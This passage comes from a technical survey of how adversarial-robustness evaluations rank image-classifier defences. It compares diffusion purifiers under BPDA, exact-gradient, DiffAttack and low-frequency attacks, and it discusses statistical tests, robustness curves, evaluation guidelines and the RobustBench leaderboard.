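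| DiffPure | 86.08% | 41.76% | 44.32 | 89.80% | 77.65% | 12.15 |
| DDPM purifier | 76.47% | 35.48% | 40.99 | 85.10% | 68.23% | 16.87 |
| Smooth energy-based purifier | 49.80% | 6.08% | 43.72 | 73.13% | 41.76% | 31.37 |

Tau is 1 under both limits, for different reasons. Under the ℓ∞ limit, the three drops differ by at most four points, while the smallest gap between neighbouring defences was almost ten. Under the ℓ2 limit, the drops differ widely, but the lower-ranked defences lost the most. The energy-based purifier trailed DiffPure by 17 points under BPDA and by 36 under the exact gradient, so BPDA gave the right order but understated the difference by more than half.

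The energy-based purifier kept its rank, but its accuracy fell severely. It labelled 84.51% of the pictures correctly before the attack. The exact-gradient attack under the ℓ∞ limit removed about 93% of that accuracy, compared with 61% for the DDPM purifier and 55% for DiffPure.

The purifier's place at the bottom depends on Du and colleagues' choice, before the attack, to use its smooth version, which is the one the 6.08% describes. The original network, listed under its exact gradient, which equals the BPDA gradient, would probably have ranked first, about 12 points above DiffPure. Using exact gradients for every defence therefore doesn't guarantee a fair ranking.

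Du and colleagues also defended the CIFAR-10 classifier with DDPM purifiers trained on other datasets, including CINIC-10, which combines pictures from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and a set of food pictures.

| Purifier's training pictures | BPDA | Exact gradient | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 76.47% | 35.48% | 40.99 |
| CINIC-10 | 43.33% | 37.89% | 5.44 |
| Food | 36.86% | 7.65% | 29.21 |

Under BPDA, the purifier trained on CIFAR-10 looks far more robust than the one trained on CINIC-10. Under the exact gradient, the CINIC-10 purifier is slightly ahead, by about 12 images out of 510. Du and colleagues reasonably call the two comparable, but they don't explain why BPDA was almost as strong as the exact gradient against the CINIC-10 purifier and so much weaker than it against the CIFAR-10 one. Since all three purifiers are of the same type, a defence's design alone doesn't determine how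 much BPDA overestimates its robustness.

### Two diffusion purifiers under DiffAttack

DiffPure ranks above the DDPM purifier under both BPDA and exact gradients, but below it under DiffAttack. The exact-gradient rows below use AutoAttack's adaptive-step version of PGD to match DiffAttack's setup.

| Attack | Scoring | DiffPure | DDPM purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack | as first published | 46.88% | 54.69% |
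| DiffAttack | one new purification | 55.49% | 64.70% |
| DiffAttack | 50 new purifications | 61.57% | 67.65% |
| Exact gradient | one purification | 45.69% | 40.20% |
| Exact gradient | 50 purifications | 42.75% | 35.29% |

The first row is weak evidence. Du and colleagues list the matching accuracy on unattacked pictures as 87.50% for DiffPure but 100% for the DDPM purifier, which suggests that the DDPM purifier's 54.69% counts only pictures the system classified correctly before the attack. Counting the others as errors would lower that figure to between 47% and 49%, close to DiffPure's score.

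The DDPM purifier is still six to nine points ahead in the re-scored rows, which don't have this problem. With 50 purifications, replacing DiffAttack with the exact-gradient attack lowered DiffPure's score by 18.82 points and the DDPM purifier's by 32.36. Because the DDPM purifier lost 13.54 points more, its six-point lead became a seven-point deficit.

It is less clear why DiffAttack was so much weaker against the DDPM purifier. Du and colleagues point to DiffAttack's use of the segment-wise method there, instead of the adjoint method it used for DiffPure. But the code they print to show that the segment-wise gradient is approximate only applies the chain rule to the initial noising step, and that calculation is exact.

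The explanation also fits poorly with other results, in which the adjoint method is usually the weaker of the two. The cause could be DiffAttack's extra loss, the weight on that loss, or a mistake elsewhere in the code. When Kassis and colleagues rebuilt DiffAttack with exact gradients, the extra loss made little difference to DiffPure on CIFAR-10, but they did not test the DDPM purifier.

### DiffPure against GDMP

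GDMP and DiffPure also swapped places in the ranking when Kassis and colleagues corrected the gradients in three attacks. In the scores below, a picture counts as broken if any of ten purifications fails. The "before" columns come from Wang, Fu and colleagues.

| Attack | DiffPure, before | GDMP, before | DiffPure, corrected | GDMP, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 31.05% | 36.91% | 17.19% | 7.03% |
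| DiffAttack | 33.79% | 37.70% | 15.63% | 3.91% |
| DiffHammer | 22.66% | 27.54% | 10.16% | 7.81% |

GDMP scored higher than DiffPure under all three attacks before the correction and lower under all three afterwards. (Kassis and colleagues print the two standard scores swapped, and on their version GDMP would have led under only two of the three.) DiffPure's scores fell by 12 to 18 points and GDMP's by 20 to 34.

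Missing guidance terms would explain why the drops were uneven, since they make the gradient wrong for GDMP but not for DiffPure. The mismatch between fine and coarse steps in the earlier code affected both defences.

Changing the pictures and the standard attack could also affect one defence more than the other, so the gradient may not have caused the whole reversal in the table. But two other results support DiffPure's lead on CIFAR-10. Lee and Kim found DiffPure ahead under both BPDA and the surrogate. Kassis and colleagues also found it ahead under BPDA, by 32.81% to 27.73% when any failure counts and by 72.27% to 53.52% under a majority vote.

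BPDA is a cruder approximation than the faulty gradients were meant to be, but it ranked these two defences correctly. It leaves out the derivatives of both purifiers, so it overestimated their robustness by similar amounts, about 16 points for DiffPure and 21 for GDMP relative to the corrected standard attack. A more sophisticated attack that handles only one defence properly can rank the two less accurately than a crude attack that mishandles both.

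DiffPure's advantage on CIFAR-10 doesn't carry over to ImageNet. With the DeiT-S classifier, Kassis and colleagues found robust accuracy of 21.09% for DiffPure and 20.70% for GDMP when an attack succeeded if any of eight purified copies of an image was misclassified. The difference is one image out of 256. Under a majority vote, the two defences tied. GDMP also uses different settings on the two datasets. On ImageNet it runs one round of purification instead of four and uses SSIM guidance instead of MSE. DiffPure's lead is therefore specific to the versions of the two defences tested on CIFAR-10.

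### Scores taken from each defence's own paper

A reader who builds a league table from the original papers compares the designers' attacks as well as their defences. Three purifiers show how misleading this can be:

| Purifier | Original score | Attacker's gradient in the original test | Majority vote of 128, exact gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| MimicDiffusion | 92.67% | omitted the guidance terms | 27.73% |
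| GDMP | 90.06% | ignored the purifier | 32.81% |
| DiffPure | 70.64% | adjoint method | 47.72% |

The order is completely reversed, so tau is −1. The scores in the last column come from Kassis and colleagues, who used a larger classifier and a vote over 128 purifications instead of a single purification, so the gradient isn't the only change. Counting a defence as failed if any of the 128 purifications fails gives the same reversed order, with scores of 4.3% for MimicDiffusion, 5.47% for GDMP and 17.58% for DiffPure.

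DiffPure came last in the original scores partly because its designers tested it with a stronger attack. They used the adjoint method, which approximates the purifier's derivatives, while the original GDMP attack targeted only the classifier. A defence can therefore rank lower in a table of self-reported scores because its designers tested it more rigorously.

### Which designs gain most from a weak gradient

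The number of purification steps doesn't predict how far BPDA will overrate a defence. BPDA discards all the purifier's derivatives, however many steps there are. In Lee and Kim's tests, ADP with up to eight steps and DiffPure with 100 had almost the same drop. In the ℓ∞ tests by Du and colleagues, the energy-based purifier with 1,500 steps dropped about as far as the diffusion purifiers with 100.

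The purifier's length matters more when the attack uses a surrogate process to approximate gradients. A surrogate that fits in memory covers a smaller share of a long purifier's steps, so using one raises the measured robustness of multi-round purifiers more than that of short ones.

Guidance, heavy randomness and piecewise-linear networks can each inflate a defence's score under particular attacks, but DISCO shows that a defence can look robust under BPDA without any of them. DISCO is deterministic and its full gradient fits in memory, so its entire score came from the evaluator deciding not to use that gradient.

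### How much of each change comes from the gradient

Most of the published comparisons changed something else along with the gradient:

| Comparison | Tau | Other known changes |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and Kim, four defences | 0.67 | more attack steps for the purifiers; AutoAttack for DISCO |
| Lee and Kim, three kinds of guidance | 0.33 | more attack steps |
| Du and colleagues, three purifiers | 1 | none |
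| Du and colleagues, three training sets | 0.33 | none |
| DiffAttack against the exact gradient | −1 | attack loss |
| DiffPure and GDMP, before and after correction | −1 | pictures; type of standard attack |
| Original papers against Kassis and colleagues | −1 | pictures, classifier, attack and scoring |

The extra steps in Lee and Kim's tests are unlikely to matter much. They used 100 steps for BPDA and 200 for PGD, and doubling the steps would have to remove more than 50 points from GDMP's score to explain its drop. The extra steps are especially unlikely to explain the guidance comparison, because the three versions differed only in guidance and the range of their scores grew from less than two points to more than 31.

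In the three comparisons with a tau of −1, more things changed besides the gradient than in the other comparisons. Two of the three also involve only two defences, so their tau can only be 1 or −1. All three show that the published order was unreliable, but they give a poor estimate of how often a better gradient alone would overturn a ranking.

Using the same attack on every defence can still give a misleading ranking. DiffPure kept 63.60% accuracy in Lee and Kim's test with AutoAttack and surrogate gradients, almost the same as the 63.38% that the best adversarially trained classifier of that size kept under AutoAttack. But AutoAttack suits a deterministic classifier much better than a random purifier like DiffPure, and PGD lowered DiffPure's accuracy to 46.84%. Every score is an upper bound on robustness, so it is better to compare the lowest score that any sound attack has produced for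 each defence. On that basis, the adversarially trained classifier leads by more than 16 points.

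## Testing whether a difference in rank is real

Even with correct gradients and a well-tuned attack, one defence can outrank another by luck in the sample of pictures or because of the limit the evaluator set on how much the attack can change them. Evaluators usually fix only one limit, and a different sample or limit might have reversed the order.

### How much a score depends on the sample

Suppose an attack leaves a share $\hat p$ of $n$ randomly chosen pictures correctly classified. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the share it would leave on all such pictures is

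$$\hat p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

| Score | Pictures | Margin | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48.05%, DiffPure, from Kassis and colleagues | 256 | ±6.1 points | 41.9% to 54.2% |
| 42.75%, DiffPure, from Du and colleagues | 510 | ±4.3 points | 38.5% to 47.0% |
| 48%, on the full CIFAR-10 test set | 10,000 | ±1.0 point | 47.0% to 49.0% |

The two published scores are 5.3 points apart, but the choice of pictures alone could explain that difference. With separate random samples of these sizes, gaps of up to 7.5 points are unsurprising. The interval also accounts only for the choice of pictures, so if the attack was weak, true robustness may be well below the lower end.

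Halving the margin of error takes four times as many pictures. *Safety Game* (2025), a paper on language-model safety, addresses this with a benchmark of 11,435 questions. Evaluators of purifiers can rarely test that many pictures when each one takes minutes to attack.

Nie and colleagues checked whether their 512 pictures were enough by comparing scores for adversarially trained networks with those on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses larger test sets. Most scores differed by less than 1.5 points, and the order stayed the same. On ImageNet, one network scored 31.06% on the sample and 29.22% on RobustBench, and another scored 26.95% and 26.24%. Both sample scores were too high, as they would be if the sample contained slightly too many easy pictures. Using the same pictures for every defence cancels part of this error when their scores are compared, but not when the scores come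 from papers that used different pictures.

### Comparing two defences on the same pictures

When two defences face the same pictures, the evaluator can count how often each succeeds where the other fails. Here are invented results for defences A and B on 256 pictures:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 90 | 33 |
| **A wrong** | 15 | 118 |

A scores 48.0% and B scores 41.0% on the same 256 pictures. The defences agree on 208 of these, so only the other 48 help show which is better, and A does better on 33 of them. If the two scores came from separate samples, the gap would be 7.0 ± 8.6 points, which is inconclusive.

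McNemar's test asks how surprising that split would be if the defences were equally robust, so that each of the 48 pictures was a fair coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 33 to 15 would happen about 1.3% of the time. A quick version of the test computes

$$\frac{(33-15)^2}{33+15}=6.75$$

and compares it with 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level. The paired interval for the gap is 7.0 ± 5.2 points, which excludes zero.

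The separate intervals for A and B, 41.9% to 54.2% and 35.0% to 47.0%, overlap even though the paired test finds a difference. Overlap is therefore poor evidence that two defences are equally good. *StyleAT* (2026), which proposes a defence for face recognition, treats overlapping intervals as a sign that its defence and a rival have similar robust accuracy. It computes the intervals with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new test set from the old one, with replacement, and recalculates the score. Recalculating the gap between the two defences on each new test set would have given a paired interval.

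*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) and *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) already apply McNemar's test to results from matched prompts. Both study guardrails, which stop language models from answering harmful requests. Kassis and colleagues give no error bars for their purifier scores because, they explain, these would have taken too much computation. That is a fair reason not to repeat the attacks, but the intervals above and McNemar's test need only a list of which pictures survived, which the evaluator already has.

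### Gaps of one or two points

McNemar's test needs at least six disagreements to find a significant difference at the 5% level. If all six favour the same defence, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)^6, or 3.1%, but with five it is 6.3%. On 256 pictures, a gap of less than 2.3 percentage points is therefore never significant.

The same limit applies when comparing two attacks on one defence. Under a majority vote on DiffPure, DiffHammer leads the standard attack by 1.17 points, which Kassis and colleagues rightly dismiss because it amounts to three pictures. The exact gradient's lead of 11 pictures over the surrogate is harder to judge without the paired counts. If both attacks faced the same 256 pictures, that lead is significant only if their results differed on at most 25 of them. A split of 18 to 7 would be significant, but 19 to 8 would fall just short.

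In the tests by Du and colleagues with one purification per picture, DiffPure led the DDPM purifier by two percentage points, or 10 pictures out of 510. That lead would be statistically significant only if the two defences disagreed on 20 pictures or fewer. They almost certainly disagreed on more, since DiffPure's own answers can change on many pictures from one run to the next.

With 50 purifications, DiffPure's lead grew to 32 pictures, which is much more convincing. Even if the two defences failed on unrelated pictures, they would disagree on about 243, and a lead of 32 would just pass the test. Pictures that are hard for one purifier are probably hard for the other too, so the two likely disagree on fewer than that, which would make the evidence stronger.

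An evaluator needs about 3,900 pictures for an 80% chance of detecting a two-point gap between two defences whose results differ on a fifth of the pictures. Du and colleagues measured a time of 18 minutes per picture for DiffPure. At that rate, the test would take about seven weeks for each defence.

A table with many defences needs a stricter significance threshold. Ten defences make 45 pairs, so even if all ten were equally robust, about two pairs would differ significantly at the 5% level by chance. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. *Auto-ART* (2026), which describes an automated robustness-testing tool, ran 21 tests, so it used a threshold of 0.05/21, or 0.0024. For 45 pairs, the threshold would be 0.0011.

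None of these tests accounts for variation between training runs. *Generating Less Certain Adversarial Examples Improves Robust Generalization* (2023) proposes a training method that slightly improved two existing ones, and supports the improvement with a t-test on scores from repeated trials. Repeated training is the right evidence for a claim about a method, because McNemar's test on one pair of networks can show only that one of those two networks is better.

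### Robustness curves

A large, well-tested gap at 8/255 still describes only one limit. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed plotting robust accuracy against the size of the permitted change instead. If $d(x)$ is the smallest change that makes the defence mislabel picture $x$, the curve is

$$\rho(\varepsilon)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbf 1[d(x_i)>\varepsilon].$$

A picture that the defence mislabels without any attack has a distance of zero. Suppose two defences have these distances on five pictures, in levels out of 255:

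| | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 | Picture 4 | Picture 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 8.2 |
| Defence B | 2 | 5 | 7 | 14 | 16 | 8.8 |
| Larger of the two | 6 | 7 | 9 | 14 | 16 | 10.4 |

At a limit of 8, A keeps three of the five pictures and B keeps two, so A leads by 60% to 40%. At 12, A keeps none and B still keeps two. The curves cross at 9, and each ranking is correct at its own limit.

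Real classifiers behave this way too. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) compared five CIFAR-10 classifiers at three commonly used limits and got a different order at each.

### How close an attack comes to the best known one

Nobody knows the true distances, so evaluators estimate them with minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest change to a picture that makes the classifier mislabel it. A poor attack overestimates these distances, which puts the curve too high. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *AttackBench* for 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks. They allowed each attack up to 2,000 queries per picture, counting each forward or backward pass through the classifier as one query.

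For each picture, they took the smallest successful change found by any of the attacks. These distances give the curve of the best known attack. The score for a single attack, called local optimality, compares its curve with that one:

$$\frac{\rho_0\varepsilon_0-A}{\rho_0\varepsilon_0-A_*}.$$

Here $\rho_0$ is the accuracy without an attack, $\varepsilon_0$ is the limit at which the best known attack leaves no picture correct, and $A$ and $A_*$ are the areas under the curves for the tested attack and the best known attack, up to that limit. Suppose a classifier's accuracy is 90% without an attack and the best known attack reduces it to zero at 10 levels, so $\rho_0\varepsilon_0$ is 9. If $A$ is 5 and $A_*$ is 4, the score is (9 − 5)/(9 − 4), or 80%. The attack's global optimality is its average score over several classifiers.

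On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ limit, two versions of APGD, the adaptive-step PGD from AutoAttack, had the top scores, 97.6% and 97.5%. But under an ℓ1 limit, which restricts the sum of all changes, APGD scored 90.9% in its original code and about 26% in the ART library. ART's version starts from five random points by default instead of one, and the extra starts used up the query allowance. ART's version might do much better with a larger allowance, so its low score is partly a result of the benchmark's rules.

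In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) found that only APGD, PDPGD, DDN and σ-zero did consistently well. Another attack, VFGA, was fast but lost much of its strength on ImageNet, so speed can be misleading. Some library versions of attacks also crashed or lacked features needed for a fair comparison. They advise evaluators to check an attack's code before relying on it, because even a well-known attack may be weak.

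### Adversarial Frontiers

No attack in AttackBench reached 100%, so combining attacks should give better curves. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) choose the combination automatically in *Adversarial Frontiers*, using a fixed number of queries per picture. Their pool contains seven minimum-norm attacks and versions of them that start from random points or aim for a particular wrong label. Each run can use up to 1,000 queries.

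The selection works as follows.

1. Run every attack on 17 training defences, and record the smallest change it has found after every 10 queries.
2. Start with no attacks in the ensemble.
3. Consider every way of adding an attack or giving an existing one more queries, and calculate how much each would raise the ensemble's average optimality per extra query.
4. Make the best of these changes, and repeat until the budget runs out or nothing helps.

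Scionis and colleagues saved the ensembles at budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries. Each extends the previous one, so an evaluator can start with the smallest and continue later. On 13 defences not used in the selection, average optimality was within 0.4 points of its value on the training defences.

With 12,000 queries and the standard ℓ2 limits, the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 new defences and lowered accuracy by 1.5 points more on average. But under the standard ℓ∞ limits, it matched or beat AutoAttack on only five and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points less on average. Its main advantage under ℓ∞ is that one run produces a whole curve.

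To rank defences, Scionis and colleagues introduce the Defense Optimality Index. They build an imaginary best defence by taking, for each picture, the largest distance that any defence in the group achieves. The index is the area under a defence's curve divided by the area under the imaginary defence's curve. The area under a curve equals the average distance, so the index for defence $f$ is simply

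$$\mathrm{DOI}(f)=\frac{\sum_i d(x_i;f)}{\sum_i\max_g d(x_i;g)}.$$

In the five-picture example, A scores 8.2/10.4, or 79%, and B scores 8.8/10.4, or 85%. B ranks first although A leads at the limit of 8.

The denominator is the same for every defence, so the index ranks them by average distance. Adding a new defence to the group can change all the scores but can't reorder the existing ones. The average also gives large distances a lot of weight. B wins because of two pictures that are very hard to attack, which matters little to a user whose attackers can't make changes that large. The index removes the need to choose a limit, but it does so by weighting all parts of the curve equally.

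Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 and 10 ImageNet defences, using 1,000 pictures for each. Nearly all are adversarially trained networks, though they were trained against different kinds of change. The table compares some of the CIFAR-10 results, all from the 12,000-query ensemble:

| Network (lead author) | Type of limit | Accuracy at standard limit | Rank | Index | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
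| C4 (Cui) | ℓ∞ | 67.9% | 1 | 83.8% | 2 |
| C6 (Gowal) | ℓ∞ | 66.7% | 3 | 87.7% | 1 |
| C6 (Gowal) | ℓ2 | 62.7% | 13 | 54.2% | 16 |
| C8 (Jiang) | ℓ2 | 62.2% | 14 | 73.9% | 3 |
| C9 (Maini) | ℓ2 | 58.9% | 15 | 60.4% | 7 |

The index changes the ranking considerably under the ℓ2 limit. C8, which its designers trained against ℓ1 changes, rises from 14th place to third because it holds up well against changes larger than the standard limit. Kendall's tau between the two rankings is 0.71.

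Under the ℓ∞ limit, the orders are almost the same. Three networks score 0% at 8/255, and tau is 0.94 for the other 17. The change at the top is also hard to judge, because C4 beat C6 at the standard limit by only 12 pictures out of 1,000. The index is more useful at the bottom, where it separates the three networks that scored 0%, giving them 13.5%, 10.3% and 1.3%.

Scionis and colleagues emphasise that 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking when they varied the ℓ2 limit. Some of that movement probably means little, because every curve eventually approaches zero, where a few images can change a defence's rank by several places. A confidence band around each curve would show which crossings are real.

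To save computation, they also suggest rejecting a new defence if its curve after 4,000 queries lies entirely below an established defence's curve after 12,000, because more queries could only lower the new defence's curve further. This settles the order under their ensemble, but not the order of true robustness, because a better attack might lower the established defence's curve below the new one's.

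### Curves for random defences

Neither AttackBench nor *Adversarial Frontiers* tests a purification defence. Scionis and colleagues say their method doesn't faithfully evaluate defences with obfuscated gradients or non-differentiable parts, because every attack in its pool relies on gradients.

A randomised defence can also appear less robust than it is, because a minimum-norm attack keeps the smallest change that has ever fooled the classifier. A single chance error on an almost unchanged picture would give a distance near zero, even if the defence usually classifies that picture correctly.

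An evaluator could instead define the distance by a majority vote or an average over many runs, and use EOT for the gradients. This would take a great deal of computation, since 12,000 queries are 30 times as many as a 200-step PGD attack uses. Running PGD with EOT at three or four limits would give a rough curve with much less computation.

### An attack that leaves almost nothing to rank

Changing the kind of limit can matter more than changing its size. Kassis and colleagues argue that ordinary attacks alter each pixel separately, and that the purifier's noise easily hides these fine-grained changes. They designed a low-frequency attack, which makes smoother changes that spread over neighbouring pixels.

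The attack adapts UnMarker, a method for removing hidden watermarks from pictures. It adds a change $\delta$ to the picture and passes the result through a chain of filters $F$, which replace each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. Every pixel has its own weights, and the attack learns them together with $\delta$ by minimising

$$\ell\big(F(x+\delta),y\big)+c\,\max\big(\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,F(x+\delta))-0.05,\;0\big).$$

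The first term falls as the purified picture moves towards a wrong label. The second term penalises visible changes, measured by LPIPS, a perceptual distance that compares two pictures by a neural network's internal features. The penalty applies only when this distance is above 0.05, and the attack discards any result that exceeds this threshold.

Kassis and colleagues tested DiffPure and GDMP with five classifiers under a majority vote, and the highest accuracy left was 3.13%. For two of the classifiers, the results compare with their AutoAttack scores as follows:

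| Dataset and classifier | Purifier | AutoAttack, ℓ∞ | Low-frequency attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | DiffPure | 47.7% | 3.1% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | GDMP | 32.8% | 0.4% |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S | DiffPure | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S | GDMP | 32.8% | 0.4% |

The ordinary interval formula is unreliable for scores like these. For 0 correct out of 256, it gives a margin of zero, as if the result were certain. *0%, 45%, or 99%* therefore uses Wilson intervals, which work better near 0% and 100%. The Wilson interval is 0% to 1.5% for a score of zero, and 1.6% to 6.0% for DiffPure's 3.13%.

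On CIFAR-10, DiffPure withstood the attack on eight pictures and GDMP on one. If both faced the same pictures, this difference would be statistically significant under McNemar's test, with a p-value of at most 0.039. But it has no practical value, because an attacker succeeds on about 97% or more of pictures against either purifier. On ImageNet, GDMP is ahead by a single picture, which is not evidence that it is more robust.

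These results don't replace the scores at 8/255 or 4/255, because the low-frequency attack may change individual pixels by more than those limits allow. Whether the comparison is fair depends on whether people would notice the changes. Kassis and colleagues took the threshold of 0.05 from earlier work and showed example pictures, but didn't run a study with viewers. Luck may also have helped the attack on ImageNet, because it stops at the first successful vote and each vote uses only eight purifications.

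MimicDiffusion was left out of this test for lack of time. An adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure scored 0.78% on CIFAR-10, no better than the others. Every tested defence fails at this threshold, so the results can't be used to rank them. Smaller thresholds, such as 0.01 and 0.02, would give a robustness curve for perceptual changes and might show differences between the purifiers again.

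## Standards for running and reporting adaptive evaluations

Two papers can attack the same purifier with different gradients, step counts, scoring rules and test images, which makes their scores hard to compare. Since 2019, researchers have proposed several sets of rules for running and reporting adaptive evaluations. Most of the rules came from re-tests of particular defences, and each targets a mistake someone had made.

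### Guidelines from 2019 to 2022

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, collected the most common mistakes in a checklist. They ask first for a precise threat model, because nobody can refute a claim of robustness that doesn't specify what the attacker may do. They also ask evaluators to assume the attacker knows how the defence works. A defender may keep something secret only if it is easy to replace and attackers can't extract it by querying the system. Noise that a purifier draws afresh on every run meets both conditions, but a fixed random vector added to the defence's output doesn't, because an attacker can recover it by subtraction.

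Their other main rules, with the mistakes they guard against, include:

| Rule | Mistake |
|---|---|
| Attack the whole defence, and adapt the loss to it | using a standard attack that ignores the defence |
| Try a gradient-free attack, and examples made for a similar network | trusting masked gradients |
| Fix the random choices and check that the attack then succeeds | blaming randomness for a broken attack |
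| Double the number of steps | stopping too early |
| Try any new attack on a defence known to be weak | relying on an attack that can't break anything |
| Count the strongest attack on each picture | comparing defences under different attacks |
| Quote the lowest known score for a rival defence | comparing with a score that is out of date |
| Release the code and trained networks | leaving errors where nobody can find them |

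Counting a picture as broken if any attack breaks it can lower a defence's score considerably. Suppose one attack breaks pictures 1 to 40 out of 100, and another breaks pictures 21 to 60. Accuracy is 60% under each attack alone, but only 40 pictures withstand both, so the defence should score 40%.

The rule about releasing code came from re-testing the ICLR 2018 defences, which took Athalye and colleagues five times as long to rebuild as to attack. Carlini and colleagues warn against following the checklist mechanically and call its items "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation.

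Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They re-tested thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and used only known techniques to substantially lower the accuracy of every one. Designers had often reused an adaptive attack written for an earlier defence without changing it to suit their own.

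Tramèr and colleagues advise evaluators to start with a simple attack on the whole defence and add complexity only when that fails. Attacking the full defence, or something close to it, was part of their attack on seven of the thirteen defences they studied. They also recommend a consistent loss, in which a higher value always means a stronger attack.

Even ordinary cross-entropy isn't fully consistent, because a correctly classified input can have a higher loss than a misclassified one. Suppose the right label has a probability of 0.40 and two wrong labels have 0.30 each. The classifier is right, and the loss is −ln 0.40, or 0.92. If the right label instead has 0.45 and a single wrong label has 0.55, the classifier is wrong, but the loss is lower, at 0.80. The margin, defined as the highest wrong-label probability minus the right label's probability, orders the two cases correctly, at −0.10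 and +0.10.

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-tested nine defences that run an iterative process on each input, and compared each with its underlying classifier alone. The table shows six of the nine, on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Defence | How it works | Original score | Re-test | Classifier alone | Slowdown |
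|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-adversary | raises confidence in the classifier's first answer | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| ADP | adds noise, then denoises | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |
| HD | raises the loss summed over all classes | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Natural supervision | lowers a loss that needs no labels | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| SODEF | passes features through a differential equation | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
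| AID-purifier | makes the picture look unattacked to a detector | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |

ADP falls from second place to last. But this ranking partly reflects the classifiers, because most of these defences were added to a network that was already robust. It is more useful to compare each defence with its classifier alone, and four of the six are less robust than the classifier without them. The 5.5-point loss for AID-purifier is convincing, but the one-point loss for natural supervision is too small to establish without paired counts.

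At least two of the original tests shared a mistake unrelated to gradients. Their designers ran AutoAttack on the classifier without the defence, then tested the defended classifier on the resulting images. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails, so most of the images generated against a robust classifier were unaltered. SODEF's accuracy was 60.9% on images produced this way. It was 52.2% when Croce and colleagues used PGD with adaptive step sizes and included the altered images that had failed to fool the undefended classifier.

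They added this precaution to the 2019 advice, along with a black-box test of whether the defence is more robust than its underlying classifier. For defences with unusable gradients, they suggest trying several versions of BPDA. One version, which averages the gradients over all the intermediate images produced during purification, reduced the robust accuracy of another of the nine defences from a reported 51.02% to 3.7%.

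### Rules for diffusion purifiers

Later papers adapted this advice to diffusion purifiers. Lee and Kim rank direct backpropagation first, the surrogate second and the adjoint method last, and prefer PGD with EOT to AutoAttack. Kassis and colleagues add a majority vote, and Du and colleagues score saved examples in a separate step.

The researchers all agree that an attack should follow the exact gradient of the whole defence when that gradient is available and useful. Tramèr and colleagues also advise against unnecessary loss terms, which supports Kassis and colleagues' case against DiffAttack's extra loss.

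The preference for PGD over AutoAttack may depend on how many random runs the attacker averages. Croce and colleagues attacked ADP with ten steps of APGD, averaging 200 runs per step, and left it with 33.7% robust accuracy. Lee and Kim got nearly the same result, 33.48%, from 200 PGD steps with 20 runs each. AutoAttack with few runs had left 59.53%. Noise could explain this gap by disrupting AutoAttack's step-size rule, though the tests also differed in other ways.

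Kassis and colleagues stop at the first success, while Du and colleagues score only the saved examples, so the two approaches conflict over when to score. An evaluator can combine them by letting the attack stop early but counting a success only if the example still succeeds under fresh noise.

The 2019 rule of counting the strongest attack on each picture needs the same precaution when the defence is random. The evaluator should use one set of purifications to choose the strongest example for each picture and another set to score it.

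Carlini and colleagues also say that an attack breaks a defence only if it stays within the defence's stated threat model. The low-frequency attack of Kassis and colleagues may not meet this condition.

### How public leaderboards handle the problem

The RobustBench leaderboard avoids most of these disputes by accepting only defences that generally have non-zero gradients, give the same output each time for a given input, and run no optimisation loop while classifying. Its maintainers argue that other defences, except those with provable guarantees, often just make gradient attacks harder. DiffPure is ineligible because its output is random.

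These restrictions let RobustBench test every entry with AutoAttack. AutoAttack's code prints a warning when a model's outputs vary for the same picture, when gradients are exactly zero, when the model appears to run an optimisation of its own, or when the black-box attack succeeds on pictures where the gradient attacks failed. The leaderboard has a column that flags entries whose AutoAttack score may be unreliable, and its maintainers welcome adaptive attacks from outside researchers, especially on those entries.

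An outside attack can change the order. MeanSparse is an operation that researchers can add to a trained network. It replaces internal values close to their mean with the mean itself, which makes the gradient zero there. The CIFAR-10 list on RobustBench and its CIFAR-100 list both include a leading network with and without MeanSparse:

| Data | Network | AutoAttack | Lowest known accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
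| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | the same with MeanSparse | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-70-16 | 42.67% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100 | the same with MeanSparse | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse seemed to add 1.57 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.11 on CIFAR-100. Under APGD with BPDA, its scores were 0.61 and 0.41 points below those of the original networks. RobustBench ranks entries by the lowest known accuracy, so both MeanSparse networks rank second instead of first. MeanSparse had met the entry rules, so the rules reduce the need for adaptive attacks but don't remove it.

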